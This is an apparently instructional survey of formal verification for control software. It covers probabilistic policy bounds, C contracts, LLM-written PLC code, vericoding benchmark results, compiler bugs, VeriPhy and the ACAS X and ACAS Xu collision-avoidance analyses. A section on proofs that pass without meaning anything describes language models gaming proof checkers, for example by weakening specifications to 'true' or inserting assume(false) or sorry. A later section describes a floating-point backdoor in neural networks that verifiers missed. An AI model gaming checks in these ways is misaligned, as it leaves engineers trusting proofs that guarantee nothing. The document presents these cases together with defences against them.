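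In their two-variable example with four boxes, the rule for positive x₁ and x₂ is approximately

a = −0.295 − 1.902x₁ − 1.944x₂

The rule for negative x₁ and positive x₂ has similar coefficients. At the border, where x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the two rules give −2.24 and −2.07, so a set that straddles the border is not split into separate pieces, as it might be with a tree. Tian and colleagues report verification up to 438 times faster than for ordinary networks. For a plant with 12 variables, they report proofs that cover up to seven times as many steps as those of competing tools. The number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

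### Probabilities and eventual success

Some controllers choose their actions at random, with probabilities that a network computes from the state. For these, the natural property to check is that the probability of failure within a given number of steps stays below a limit. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) compute upper bounds on this probability. They group similar states and find the lowest and highest probability of each action within a group. If a car's controller brakes with a probability between 0.90 and 0.95 everywhere in a group, and the car crashes unless it brakes, the calculation uses the worst case, a crash probability of 0.10, for the whole group.

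The bounds hold for every starting state, but they can be very loose. Bacci and Parker analysed a controller that has to hit a ball with a paddle to keep it bouncing. When they grouped states into octagons, the upper bound on the probability of failure within 20 steps was 0, which proves that the controller cannot fail in that time. When they used rectangles and a shortcut that merges groups, the bound for the same controller and starting states was 0.63.

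The octagon proof took 33 minutes for starting speeds between −1 and 1, and 2 minutes for speeds between −0.1 and 0. With harder plants, the three-hour limit allowed only much shorter horizons. For a pendulum, the researchers reached six steps, with a bound of 5.7%, which is far too high for a safety-critical system. Only the controller's choices are random in their model, so sensor noise and random disturbances would need further modelling.

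Simulation can give much lower bounds on the probability of failure. If about 3,000 independent runs produce no failures, the bound is 0.1% with 95% confidence. But this bound applies to the average over random starting states, so failure may still be certain from some of them.

Eventual success is difficult to check for a different reason, which is that no finite run can violate it. If a drone must reach its landing pad but has no deadline, it might always arrive later. One way to prove such a property is to find a quantity that can't fall below zero and shrinks by at least a fixed amount in every step until the system reaches the goal. If the drone starts 30 m away and gets at least 0.1 m closer in each step, it arrives within 300 steps. Another way is to prove a deadline directly. Schilling and colleagues proved that a nine-node tree for the mountain-car task reaches the top within 132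 steps in every run.

The tree-ensemble proofs establish that a controller is safe, but not that it succeeds. Jain and colleagues count a controller as safe if no run enters an unsafe state before it reaches the goal, so a controller that never reaches the goal can also pass. They measured success separately, in 10,000 simulated runs for most tasks.

The table lists the theoretical limits and some of the largest cases researchers have reported. A problem similar to one of these cases is a reasonable candidate for a proof. A problem with more variables, larger initial sets or a much longer horizon may need a simpler controller or a different method.

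| Property | Program and plant | In theory | Usual tool | Large cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same action near one state | Decision tree, no plant | Easy, with one small calculation per leaf | Linear programs | Atari Pong, under 2.9 s per state |
| Same action near one state | ReLU network, no plant | NP-hard | α,β-CROWN, Marabou | Lunar lander and aircraft collision avoidance |
| Safety for a fixed number of steps | Tree, piecewise linear plant | PSPACE-complete even for the simplest plants | SMT solver | Simplified Pong: 31 nodes, 5 variables, 40 steps |
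| Safety for a fixed time | Tree, nonlinear plant | Decidable up to a tolerance δ | Taylor models | Quadrotor: 177 nodes, 6 variables, 30 cycles |
| Safety for a fixed number of steps | Neural network, nonlinear plant | Decidable up to a tolerance δ | CLIPPER, CORA | Quadrotor with 12 variables |
| No unsafe state before the goal | Tree ensemble, bounded whole-number states | Decidable, since there are finitely many states | Decision diagrams | 30 trees with a depth limit of 15 |
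| Safety for all future time | Tree or linear rules | Undecidable in general | Invariants, barrier certificates | 18 variables, in a simplified plant |
| Stability near a target | Linear rules, polynomial plant | Solvers can search for certificates of a fixed degree, but may miss some | Sums of squares | Cart-pole: 4 variables |
| Low probability of failure | Random choices by a neural network | The method gives upper bounds only | Groups of states with probability intervals | 20 steps for a ball, 6 for a pendulum |
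| Success at some time | Decision tree | Undecidable in general | Shrinking quantity or deadline | Mountain car: 9 nodes, 132 steps |

### Requirements without a usable formula

Every row of the table assumes that someone can write down the states, the plant's behaviour and the property. This is difficult for a controller that works from camera images. The Atari Pong tree took the positions of the ball and paddle as numbers, and the VIPER paper notes that most verification tasks need a model in terms of such variables anyway. A closed-loop proof from pixels would also need a model of which images each state can produce in any light and weather.

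Engineers can instead assume a limit on the error of the vision system. If the system reports the distance to an obstacle to within 0.5 m, the braking car can subtract 0.5 m from every reading, and the earlier proof still applies. At 20 m/s, the car needs a reading of 36.51 m instead of 36.01 m before it may accelerate. The proof no longer involves images, but engineers need separate evidence that the error stays within 0.5 m.

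If the model allows a pedestrian to do anything, no moving car is safe, because someone could always step directly in front of it. A proof therefore has to assume limits on what pedestrians can do, such as a top speed of 2 m/s. At that speed, a pedestrian can cover 3.3 m in the 1.67 seconds a car needs to stop from 10 m/s. Either the car must slow down whenever someone is near the edge of its lane, which makes it slow in a busy street, or the model must assume that people usually stay on the pavement, which leaves out some of the accidents that matter most.

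Separate proofs about each machine may not be enough when the machines interact. Two warehouse robots can both follow the rule "move only into an empty space" and still collide if they enter the same space at once. Marzari and colleagues say it is an open problem when separate proofs are enough for a whole team.

Some goals have no agreed formula. A passenger may want a car to drive considerately, and an engineer can translate part of this into limits on acceleration and on the distance to cyclists. A verifier can prove that the car respects those limits. Passengers, cyclists and regulators must judge whether the limits capture considerate driving, since a car can satisfy all of them and still block a junction.

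## Checking the code and the machine it runs on

The proofs so far concern control rules, such as "accelerate only if the distance is large enough". A car, however, runs a compiled program on a particular chip. For the car to be safe, the rule must be safe and the software must carry it out. A closed-loop proof establishes only that the rule is safe. To verify the software, an engineer can ignore the car's motion and check whether the program computes what the rule prescribes.

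Here is the braking car's rule as ten lines of C. The inputs are five recent distance readings in millimetres, with −1 marking a missing reading, and the speed in millimetres per second. An `int` is a 32-bit whole number.

```
1   int command(int r[5], int v) {
2     int sum = 0, n = 0;
3     for (int i = 0; i < 5; i++) {
4       if (r[i] >= 0) { sum += r[i]; n++; }
5     }
6     int d = sum / n;
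7     int need = v*v/12000 + 2*v/15 + 16;
8     if (d >= need) return 2000;
9     return -6000;
10  }
```

Line 7 computes the required distance using the formula from the earlier proof, with A = 2, b = 6 and ε = 0.1. Each division rounds down by less than 1 mm, so the program adds 16 mm instead of the formula's exact 13.3 mm to compensate for the rounding. At 20 m/s it requires 36.015 m, slightly more than the exact 36.013 m.

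The rule is correct, but the program has two faults:

- If all five readings are missing, n is 0 and line 6 divides by zero. The C language leaves the outcome open. A typical PC processor stops the program, so the brakes receive no command. Many ARM chips return 0, and the car happens to brake.
- A 32-bit number can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and v*v is larger than this from 46,341 mm/s, or 167 km/h. On most machines the result then wraps round to a negative number. At 46.4 m/s, line 7 gives a required distance of −172 m, so the car accelerates whatever the readings are.

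A closed-loop analysis over real numbers cannot detect either fault, because its model has exact sensors and numbers of unlimited size. The initial set includes a state that triggers the overflow, with the car at rest 800 m from the obstacle. From there the proved rule stops the car in time, but this program accelerates all the way and hits the obstacle at 56.6 m/s.

### Contracts and weakest preconditions

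A contract sets out what a piece of code may assume on entry and must ensure on exit. For this program it could be:

- Requires: each reading is −1 or between 0 and 1,000,000, at least one reading is present, and 0 ≤ v ≤ 46,340.
- Ensures: the result is 2000 or −6000, and if it is 2000, then 12,000d ≥ v² + 1600v + 160,000.

The last inequality is the proved test C in millimetres, multiplied by 12,000 to remove the fractions. The closed-loop proof shows that any program is safe if it accelerates only when C holds, and the contract uses this inequality to require that of this program.

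To check a contract, a verifier can start from the result and work backwards, asking at each line what must be true beforehand for everything after it to go right:

1. Lines 8 and 9 are correct if d ≥ need implies the inequality in the contract.
2. Line 7 makes this true for every v that is not negative, provided that v*v fits into 32 bits. That requires v ≤ 46,340.
3. Line 6 adds the condition n ≠ 0.
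4. The loop needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before every pass. Here it is "n is the number of readings present among the first i, and sum is their total". It is true at the start, when everything is 0, and each pass preserves it. After the last pass i is 5, so n ≠ 0 means that at least one reading is present.

The condition derived at the top of the program is the weakest precondition, the least the program needs from its inputs. The verifier then uses a solver to check that the "requires" line implies this condition. A full proof also shows that the loop ends, which is easy here because 5 − i shrinks with every pass.

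The contract moves both faults out of the function, but they still need to be handled. The calling code can check whether there are any readings and brake if there are none. The speed limit has to come from the closed loop. If line 8 also tests v ≤ 40,000, the car never exceeds 40.2 m/s, because one cycle of acceleration adds at most 0.2 m/s. This bound follows from the equations of motion and can't be derived from the ten lines alone, so the proof about the code now depends on the proof about the car.

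### Finding faults without a contract

Abstract interpretation runs a program on ranges instead of single values, much as a reachability tool propagates boxes through a closed loop. If the readings lie between −1 and 1,000,000, and the analyser follows the five passes one by one, it finds that sum is between 0 and 5,000,000 and n is between 0 and 5. Because n could be 0, it warns about line 6. If v can be up to 70,000, it also warns that v*v can reach 4.9 billion. The method is sound and can cover large programs, but it raises false alarms. For example, even if at least one reading is always present, a tool that tracks only ranges still warns about line 6, because separate ranges for each reading can't express that fact.

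Bounded model checking unrolls the loop, as with the heater earlier, but represents every number by its 32 bits. A solver then looks for inputs that cause an error and returns specific examples, such as five missing readings or a speed of 46,341. The loop here always makes five passes, so the unrolled formula covers every run. If the program instead waited in a loop until a valid reading arrived, the check would cover only as many passes as the user chose.

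### Industrial control code from language models

Programmable logic controllers, or PLCs, are rugged computers that control factories, waterworks and power plants. They repeatedly read their inputs, run a program and set their outputs. Model checkers suit such programs well because they can explore every state a program can reach over any number of cycles. A typical property to check is that a tank's inlet and outlet valves are never open together.

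LLM4PLC, an early system, uses language models to write PLC programs from requirements in ordinary language. It sends each draft through a grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker, returns the errors to the language model and lets an engineer guide the process. *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this pipeline raised the pass rate from 47% to 72% on a real manufacturing testbed and cut engineering effort from hours to minutes.

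Such a figure is only as informative as the properties given to the model checker. Suppose an engineer asks for a valve to close "when the tank is full", meaning 90%, because the liquid foams. If a language model writes both the program and the property, it may take "full" to mean 100% in both. The model checker then confirms that the program meets the property, and the tank overflows. An engineer who writes or reviews the property separately might notice the mistake.

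Later projects extend the approach. Agents4PLC (2024) uses several language-model agents for generation and verification, and Spec2Control takes plain-language requirements for several plants. *SemaPLC* (2026) requires generated code to pass verification. *PLCWorld* (2026) tests generated programs in a simulated plant, which can expose a program that meets its code-level properties but still controls the plant badly. In *Trace2ST* (2026), the language model reconstructs a program from recordings of a controller's inputs and outputs. These recordings replace a written specification, so they leave unspecified any situation that did not occur during recording.

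### Success rates for verified code

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models can write a program together with a proof that it meets a given specification, a task they call vericoding. In one problem, the model must write a function that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification requires the result to contain only zeros and ones and its value to equal the sum of the two inputs. The model is given only the formal specification. If the proof checker rejects its answer, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually for five attempts in all.

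The benchmark covers Dafny, Verus (an extension of Rust) and Lean. Dafny and Verus pass most of the reasoning to SMT solvers, so the language model mainly has to supply loop invariants and intermediate claims. In Lean, the model has to direct the proof itself.

| Share of problems solved | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single language model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
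| At least one of nine language models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Arithmetic on very large numbers, at least one of nine | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

The widely quoted rates of 82%, 44% and 27% come from the middle row, so no single language model could have produced them. The gap between Dafny and Verus is relevant to controllers because Dafny's whole numbers have no upper limit, while Verus uses the machine's number types and requires a proof that nothing overflows. A Dafny proof about the ten-line program with ordinary integers would therefore miss the fault in line 7. Bursuc and colleagues name this extra proof work as one reason for Verus's lower rate. They also suspect that language models were trained on less Verus code, and that their training in Lean was mostly on mathematics.

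The problems are small, with solutions typically under 100 lines. Longer solutions failed more often, but the length of the specification hardly mattered. Adding a description in ordinary language did not help.

These language models are now more than a year old, and current ones would probably score higher on the whole benchmark. Progress had been fast on an older set of 782 Dafny programs that only needed proofs, where the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1. Researchers are also moving to larger tasks. A thesis from May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, combines the vericoding benchmark with Dalek Bench, where the task is to complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing code repository.

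### Proofs that pass without meaning anything

A language model rewarded for passing the proof checker may find ways to pass that are unrelated to the task. Human programmers make the same mistakes by accident. The ten-line program can illustrate three of these mistakes.

Suppose someone weakens the contract by deleting the inequality, leaving only the condition that the result is 2000 or −6000. The program `return 2000;` meets this contract but never brakes. Bursuc and colleagues saw a more extreme case, in which a language model replaced the whole condition with "true" while translating a specification. The simplest defence is to store the contract where the language model cannot edit it, as their system does. To find contracts that were weak from the start, an engineer can break the program on purpose, for instance by removing the braking command, and check that the proof fails.

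Proof languages have commands for skipping a step while a proof is unfinished, such as `assume(false)` in Dafny and Verus and `sorry` in Lean. Anything follows from a false statement, so a single such line can make every later claim provable. Assuming n > 0 just before line 6 looks more reasonable but also hides the division by zero. Software can reliably detect these commands by searching the text or having the proof checker list everything it accepted without proof.

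**A precondition that nothing satisfies** makes a contract hold for every possible program. Suppose one engineer, working in metres per second, limits v to at most 46. Another, working in a smaller unit, requires v ≥ 100 because separate code handles very low speeds. No number meets both conditions. This is the code equivalent of the plant model that contained no collisions. To check for the problem, a solver can search for an input that satisfies all the preconditions. Another test is to assert 0 = 1 at the start of the program. If the verifier proves it, the preconditions contradict each other.

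Unless a proof covers termination, it can hold for a program that never finishes, because a condition on the result can't be violated if there is no result. If a brake controller enters an endless loop before producing its result, the brakes never receive a command.

Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random successes for each combination of language and problem source. They found no cheating beyond what their filters had already caught, but about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original. In those cases the proof was valid and the language model had met the specification, but the theorem itself was at fault, which a proof checker cannot detect.

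### Real numbers and machine numbers

Most computers store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the exact sum needs one more binary digit than the format can hold. Subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0. If the computer does the subtraction before adding 1, or uses double precision, the result is 1.

Neural networks add up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and the software libraries, and because of rounding, the order can change the result. Szász and colleagues exploited this in an attack. They added a small sum to a network that recognises handwritten digits, and connected it so that one result leaves the network's answers unchanged and the other makes them wrong. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision.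 Another version, on the same graphics processor with the same library, scored 0.11% when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten at a time.

The researchers then tested these networks with ten verifier configurations, including versions of β-CROWN. All ten missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of the three that depend on the order of addition, although the latter did not activate in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. The verifiers' theorems are still true, but they describe a network that calculates with real numbers, and the network in use computes a different function.

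An attack like this requires someone to plant the backdoor, so it matters most to a manufacturer that buys networks from a supplier. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes the output very little, but even a small change can invalidate a proof that holds with almost no margin. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already used floating-point error to show that two network verifiers were unsound.

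Szász and colleagues show that one common verification method is sound if the deployed network always adds in the same known order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision, though they do not offer a finished remedy. They also point to fixed-point arithmetic, which stores fractions as scaled whole numbers and has a bounded rounding error. Distilling the network into a decision tree with simple tests also helps, because the tree only compares readings with constants and its answer cannot depend on the order of addition.

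### The compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions for the processor, and a mistake in the translation can make a proof about the source invalid for the compiled program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

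CompCert did much better than the other compilers. It comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves like the source program. The blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the study's finding that bugs in the middle end, the part that transforms and optimises the program, turned up in every other compiler but not in CompCert. The researchers had used about six years of processor time to look for errors. The proof covers the middle end, so this is good evidence that it has practical value. It does not cover the assembler and linker that turn CompCert's output into an executable file.

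Tools that check source code can also be wrong. Frama-C's *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (2011) describes how developers used Csmith to debug Frama-C, an analysis platform for C programs. Frama-C also revealed that development versions of Csmith sometimes generated programs whose behaviour the C language does not define.

### Timing and hardware

The proof for the braking car assumes that the program makes a decision at least every 0.1 s. At 20 m/s and 36.02 m from the obstacle, the car is just far enough away for the program to permit acceleration. If the car accelerates and the next decision comes 0.15 s later, it is then 33.0 m away, travelling at 20.3 m/s, and needs 34.3 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s, even though every line of the program satisfies its contract.

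According to *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a check of such a cycle must show that no permitted sequence of inputs causes a missed deadline. Engineers first need an upper bound on the program's running time, to which they add the time that more urgent tasks can take. Suppose the controller needs 40 ms and has a 100 ms deadline, and a more urgent task interrupts it every 50 ms. If each interruption lasts 20 ms, the controller finishes within 80 ms and meets its deadline. If each lasts 35 ms, there can be three interruptions, so the controller can take 145 ms and miss its deadline.

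All the proofs assume that the processor works as its manual describes and that memory keeps what the program stores, but radiation can flip a single stored bit. If the distance d is stored as 30,000 mm and the bit worth 262,144 changes, the program reads 292 m instead of 30 m. Software proofs do not cover such errors, so manufacturers use memory that corrects them, or two processors that run the same program and compare results.

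### A chain of proofs from model to machine code

Each gap so far separates one theorem from the next. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, connected the theorems for a small wheeled robot that must not run into obstacles. Their model allows the robot to choose any speed up to V if its distance d is at least εV, where ε is the longest time between decisions. Otherwise it must stop. With V = 25 cm/s and ε = 0.22 s, the robot needs at least 5.5 cm to go on driving. VeriPhy then proceeds in four steps:

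1. KeYmaera X proves that the model is safe, as for the braking car. A separate checker, itself verified, rechecks the proof, which takes 6.5 seconds for the robot.
2. The tool generates a wrapper program around an ordinary, unverified controller. The wrapper passes on a command only if the proved model allows it, and otherwise stops the robot. It also checks whether the robot's observed motion fits the model.
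3. The wrapper's formulas still use real numbers, which is why, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains, no computer can execute them directly without error. VeriPhy replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, both 32-bit whole numbers. A test can then come out true, false or unknown. For a distance between 5.4 and 5.6 cm, the test d ≥ 5.5 cm is unknown, and the wrapper stops the robot to be safe.
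4. CakeML, a verified compiler, translates the program into machine code for ARM or PC processors.

Each step has a proof that it preserves safety, so the final theorem applies to the machine code. This process would have exposed both faults in the ten-line program. VeriPhy's arithmetic replaces any result that is too large with "infinity" instead of letting it wrap round, and the division would have needed its own proof.

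The theorem still assumes that the sensor and motor drivers, which are unverified C and Python code, work correctly. It also assumes that the unverified controller doesn't overwrite the wrapper's memory and that the program doesn't run out of memory. The guarantee ends when the wrapper detects motion that doesn't fit the model. Bohrer and colleagues also list software that users have to trust, including the cores of two theorem provers, a solver for real arithmetic and some definitions that the team translated by hand.

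In tests, the robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and ran a faulty controller that sped up near the end. The wrapper intervened at about 4.6 cm, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away. The theorem assumes exact distance readings, so it does not cover the sensor's error of up to 3 cm. The researchers relied on a safety margin of about that size instead. The measured cycle time was 180 to 220 ms, mostly because of a slow sensor driver. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, follow-up work has extended the approach to a wider range of models.

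### Bugs where the proof ends

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 bugs in a study of three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. Such systems are hard to program because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all. Each of the three had a machine-checked proof and between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code.

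| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol code | 0 | – |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that a single read returns a client's entire request, and crashed when only part of it had arrived |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report incorrect programs as verified if incompatible libraries were installed |
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not rule out carrying out the same request twice |

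The researchers spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for bugs in the protocols, but found none. Mature systems without proofs have many such bugs, so the proofs were clearly useful. The 16 bugs they did find were in the assumptions around the proofs, mostly in a few hundred lines of connecting code. The tools they built to test these connections detect 13 of the 16. The study covered only three research prototypes, and the researchers advise caution in generalising from it.

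Controllers also have this kind of connecting code. Suppose the driver that supplies the speed to the ten-line program reports centimetres per second instead of millimetres. At 20 m/s, the program receives v = 2000, calculates a required distance of 0.6 m and keeps accelerating. The contract and the closed-loop proof both still hold. A test that compares one reading with a known speed would find the fault in minutes.

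## A case from aviation: the ACAS X collision-avoidance tables

Several teams have independently examined the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a synthesised controller intended for airliners. It warns pilots when another aircraft comes too close and tells them how to change their rate of climb or descent. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose to develop it as the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which dates from the 1970s. Engineers wrote and tuned the TCAS rules by hand over many years. According to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), the justification for some of them has been lost. For ACAS X, an algorithm computes the advice from a model.

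### How the algorithm computes the advice

The system has to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which another aircraft, called the intruder, comes within 500 ft (152 m) horizontally and 100 ft (30 m) vertically. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos point out in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012) that nobody can predict an encounter exactly, because sensors are noisy and pilots react differently. The designers therefore used a Markov decision process, a model that gives, for every situation and every possible advisory to the pilot, the probabilities of the situations that may follow. A near-collision carries a large penalty, and each advisory carries a small one because needless alerts disturb pilots.

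Dynamic programming then computes a score for every situation and every advisory, working backwards from later situations to earlier ones. Suppose an advisory costs 1 point, and the algorithm has already found that the next situation is worth −2 if the aircraft are drifting apart and −50 if they are still converging. Without an advisory, the chance that they are still converging is 10%, and with "climb" it is 1%. The two scores are

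no advisory: 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−50) = −6.8
climb: −1 + 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−50) = −3.48

so "climb" is better. If the chances were 1% and 0.1% instead, the scores would be −2.48 and −3.05, and the system would stay silent.

The version called run 13 has scores for 648,591,384,375 situations. Each combines the distance between the aircraft, the speed and angle at which they approach each other, their difference in height, both climb rates and the previous advisory. To save space, the system stores two smaller tables, with about 700,000 and 38 million points, and looks them up one after the other. In flight it interpolates between the nearest points and picks the advisory with the best score. There are 16 advisories, such as "do not climb" and "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more", and a message called "clear of conflict", which means the pilot need not act. The system may adjust the scores when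 the ground is near or when it must coordinate with another equipped aircraft.

### A proved region for each advisory

No advisory can save two aircraft that are already too close to manoeuvre, so a proof that ACAS X always prevents near-collisions is impossible. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked out for each advisory the situations in which following it is certain to prevent one. They made the following assumptions:

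- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed and never changes its rate of climb or descent.
- The pilot's own aircraft does not turn or change its horizontal speed.
- The system knows all positions and velocities exactly.
- The pilot starts to comply within a fixed delay and then accelerates up or down at a quarter of g (the acceleration due to gravity) or more until the aircraft reaches the advised rate.
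- During the delay, the pilot may accelerate up or down at up to a third of g.

For example, suppose the advisory is "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more", and both aircraft are flying level at the same height and closing at 1,000 ft/s. If the pilot reacts at once, the aircraft is 100 ft higher after 5.6 seconds. It must gain this height before the intruder comes within 500 ft horizontally, so the advice is safe if the intruder is at least 6,100 ft away. If the pilot takes 3 seconds to react and is accelerating downwards until then, the aircraft needs 17.1 seconds, and the safe distance grows to about 17,600 ft.

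The KeYmaera X proof has the same structure as the one for the braking car, with the safe region in place of the test C. The modelled system may issue an advisory only if the situation lies in that advisory's region. The delay, the accelerations and the size of the protected zone are parameters in the theorem, so it also applies to later versions of the table. The researchers wrote each region in two ways. The first is a formula requiring the aircraft to be far enough apart at every future moment, which suits the proof. The second is a list of inequalities that a computer can evaluate quickly, and a further proof shows that the two are equivalent. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) puts the human work on the ACAS X proof at hundreds of hours and gives a method for deriving the inequalities automatically.

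### Comparing the regions with the table

The theorem concerns a modelled system that respects the regions, which ACAS X was not designed to do. The researchers therefore compared the table's advice with the regions at all 648.6 billion points. They counted a point as a counterexample if the advice lay outside its safe region and another advisory would have been safe. With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the points.

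The other 97.7% are not all safe, because they include points at which no advisory passes the test. The percentage also depends on which points are counted. In a longer version of the work, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) looked only at about 196 billion points at which the previous message was "clear of conflict", and again found about 15 billion counterexamples, or nearly 8%.

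The designers of ACAS X considered many of these counterexamples false alarms. The system often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later if necessary, but the first proof assumed that the pilot follows the same advice forever. The researchers therefore proved larger regions for the 2016 paper, in which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still prevent the near-collision. This reduced the counterexamples to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

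One counterexample from 2015 shows how advice can cause a near-collision. An aircraft is climbing at 3,000 ft/min. The intruder is 4,000 ft away and 1,200 ft higher, and is descending at 3,000 ft/min. They approach each other horizontally at 180 ft/s. If neither pilot acts, the climbing aircraft passes about 1,000 ft above the intruder. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once, the two aircraft pass 22 seconds later, 67 ft apart vertically. The main cause was an error in the table's estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers set about improving. They had independently found a similar case in their own simulations.

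In a counterexample from 2016, both aircraft are descending, the lower one at 2,000 ft/min and the intruder, 300 ft above it, at 3,000 ft/min. The table's advisory for the lower aircraft is to maintain its descent. If its pilot needs 5 seconds to react and cannot follow a second advisory until 2 seconds after that, the second advisory comes too late to prevent a near-collision, whether it is to climb or to descend at 2,500 ft/min, the steepest descent the system can advise. A first advisory of "Do not descend" would have prevented the near-collision.

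The developers also received counterexamples as test cases for the complete system. They tolerated some of these counterexamples because fixing them would have disturbed pilots more often. Jeannin and colleagues were discussing three ways to use the proved regions in ACAS X itself. The optimisation could penalise advisories outside their regions, a final check could replace an unsafe advisory before it reaches the pilot, or the system could include the regions in the scores it adjusts in flight.

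The comparison covers only the points in the table, and Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test rather than a verification. Between two points, the system interpolates the scores and can select an advisory that is best at neither. Suppose three advisories score 10, 0 and 6 at one point and 0, 10 and 6 at the next. Halfway between the points, the scores are 5, 5 and 6, so the system issues the third advisory, which the comparison did not examine at either point.

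*Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) applied probabilistic verification to a Markov decision process based on the designers' own. Jeannin and colleagues object that such an analysis shares many of the design's assumptions and the errors from dividing continuous motion into steps. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) drops the assumption that the intruder never reacts. It treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder's pilot decides independently and may make matters worse out of confusion.

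### From a table to 45 neural networks

ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, has five advisories: clear of conflict, and weak or strong turns to the left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second respectively. An early version used a table of more than 2 GB, which was a concern for certified aircraft computers. Researchers replaced it with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 MB in total. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are at the same height. It has 300 ReLU units and gives every advisory a score, and the lowest score is best.

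In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks. Their solver, also called Reluplex, starts its search for a violation with values that may contradict some of the ReLU units, and corrects these contradictions one at a time. If a unit needs repeated correction, the solver checks its "on" and "off" cases separately. After it had split about 10% of the units, the bounds it had computed often fixed all the others as on or off. The table lists seven of the ten properties.

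| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
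| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

The other three properties held. The researchers later judged the 35 violations in the second row acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. They also acknowledge that Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, so it cannot fully guarantee soundness.

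Each of these properties concerns a single decision. None involves the motion of the aircraft, so even proving all of them would not show that the system prevents collisions.

### Fifty-four right turns

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop under assumptions that favour the system. The sensors are exact, the aircraft obeys every advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They also changed the controller slightly to round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before it runs a network. This leaves finitely many inputs, so the analysis can run the networks on them.

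The analysis works backwards from every possible near-collision. It computes where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and keeps only the states in which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the near-collision. It then repeats this step, going back one second at a time. If it reaches a state in which the aircraft are farther apart than the system's range of 60,760 ft, the rounded controller is unsafe. Bak and Tran then replay the encounter without rounding. Their first attempt to prove the system safe usually produced a counterexample within a minute, and the original networks failed in the replay too.

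In one such encounter, both aircraft are at the same height. The slower one carries the system and flies at 114 ft/s, and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 ft/s. If neither turned, they would pass about 4,300 ft apart. The table shows what happens instead. The direction is the angle between the slower aircraft's nose and the intruder, so 180° is directly behind.

| Time | Distance | Direction of the intruder | Advice |
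|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 61,462 ft | 165° to the left | Clear of conflict |
| 7 s | 54,540 ft | 166° to the left | Weak right |
| 17 s | 44,683 ft | 179° to the right | Weak right |
| 40 s | 21,883 ft | 142° to the right | Weak right |
| 54 s | 7,604 ft | 120° to the right | Strong right |
| 61 s | 254 ft | 77° to the right | Near-collision |

From the seventh second on, the networks advise a right turn 54 times in a row. The aircraft turns through 88 degrees and flies into the intruder's path. The networks' tendency to repeat the last advisory may be part of the reason.

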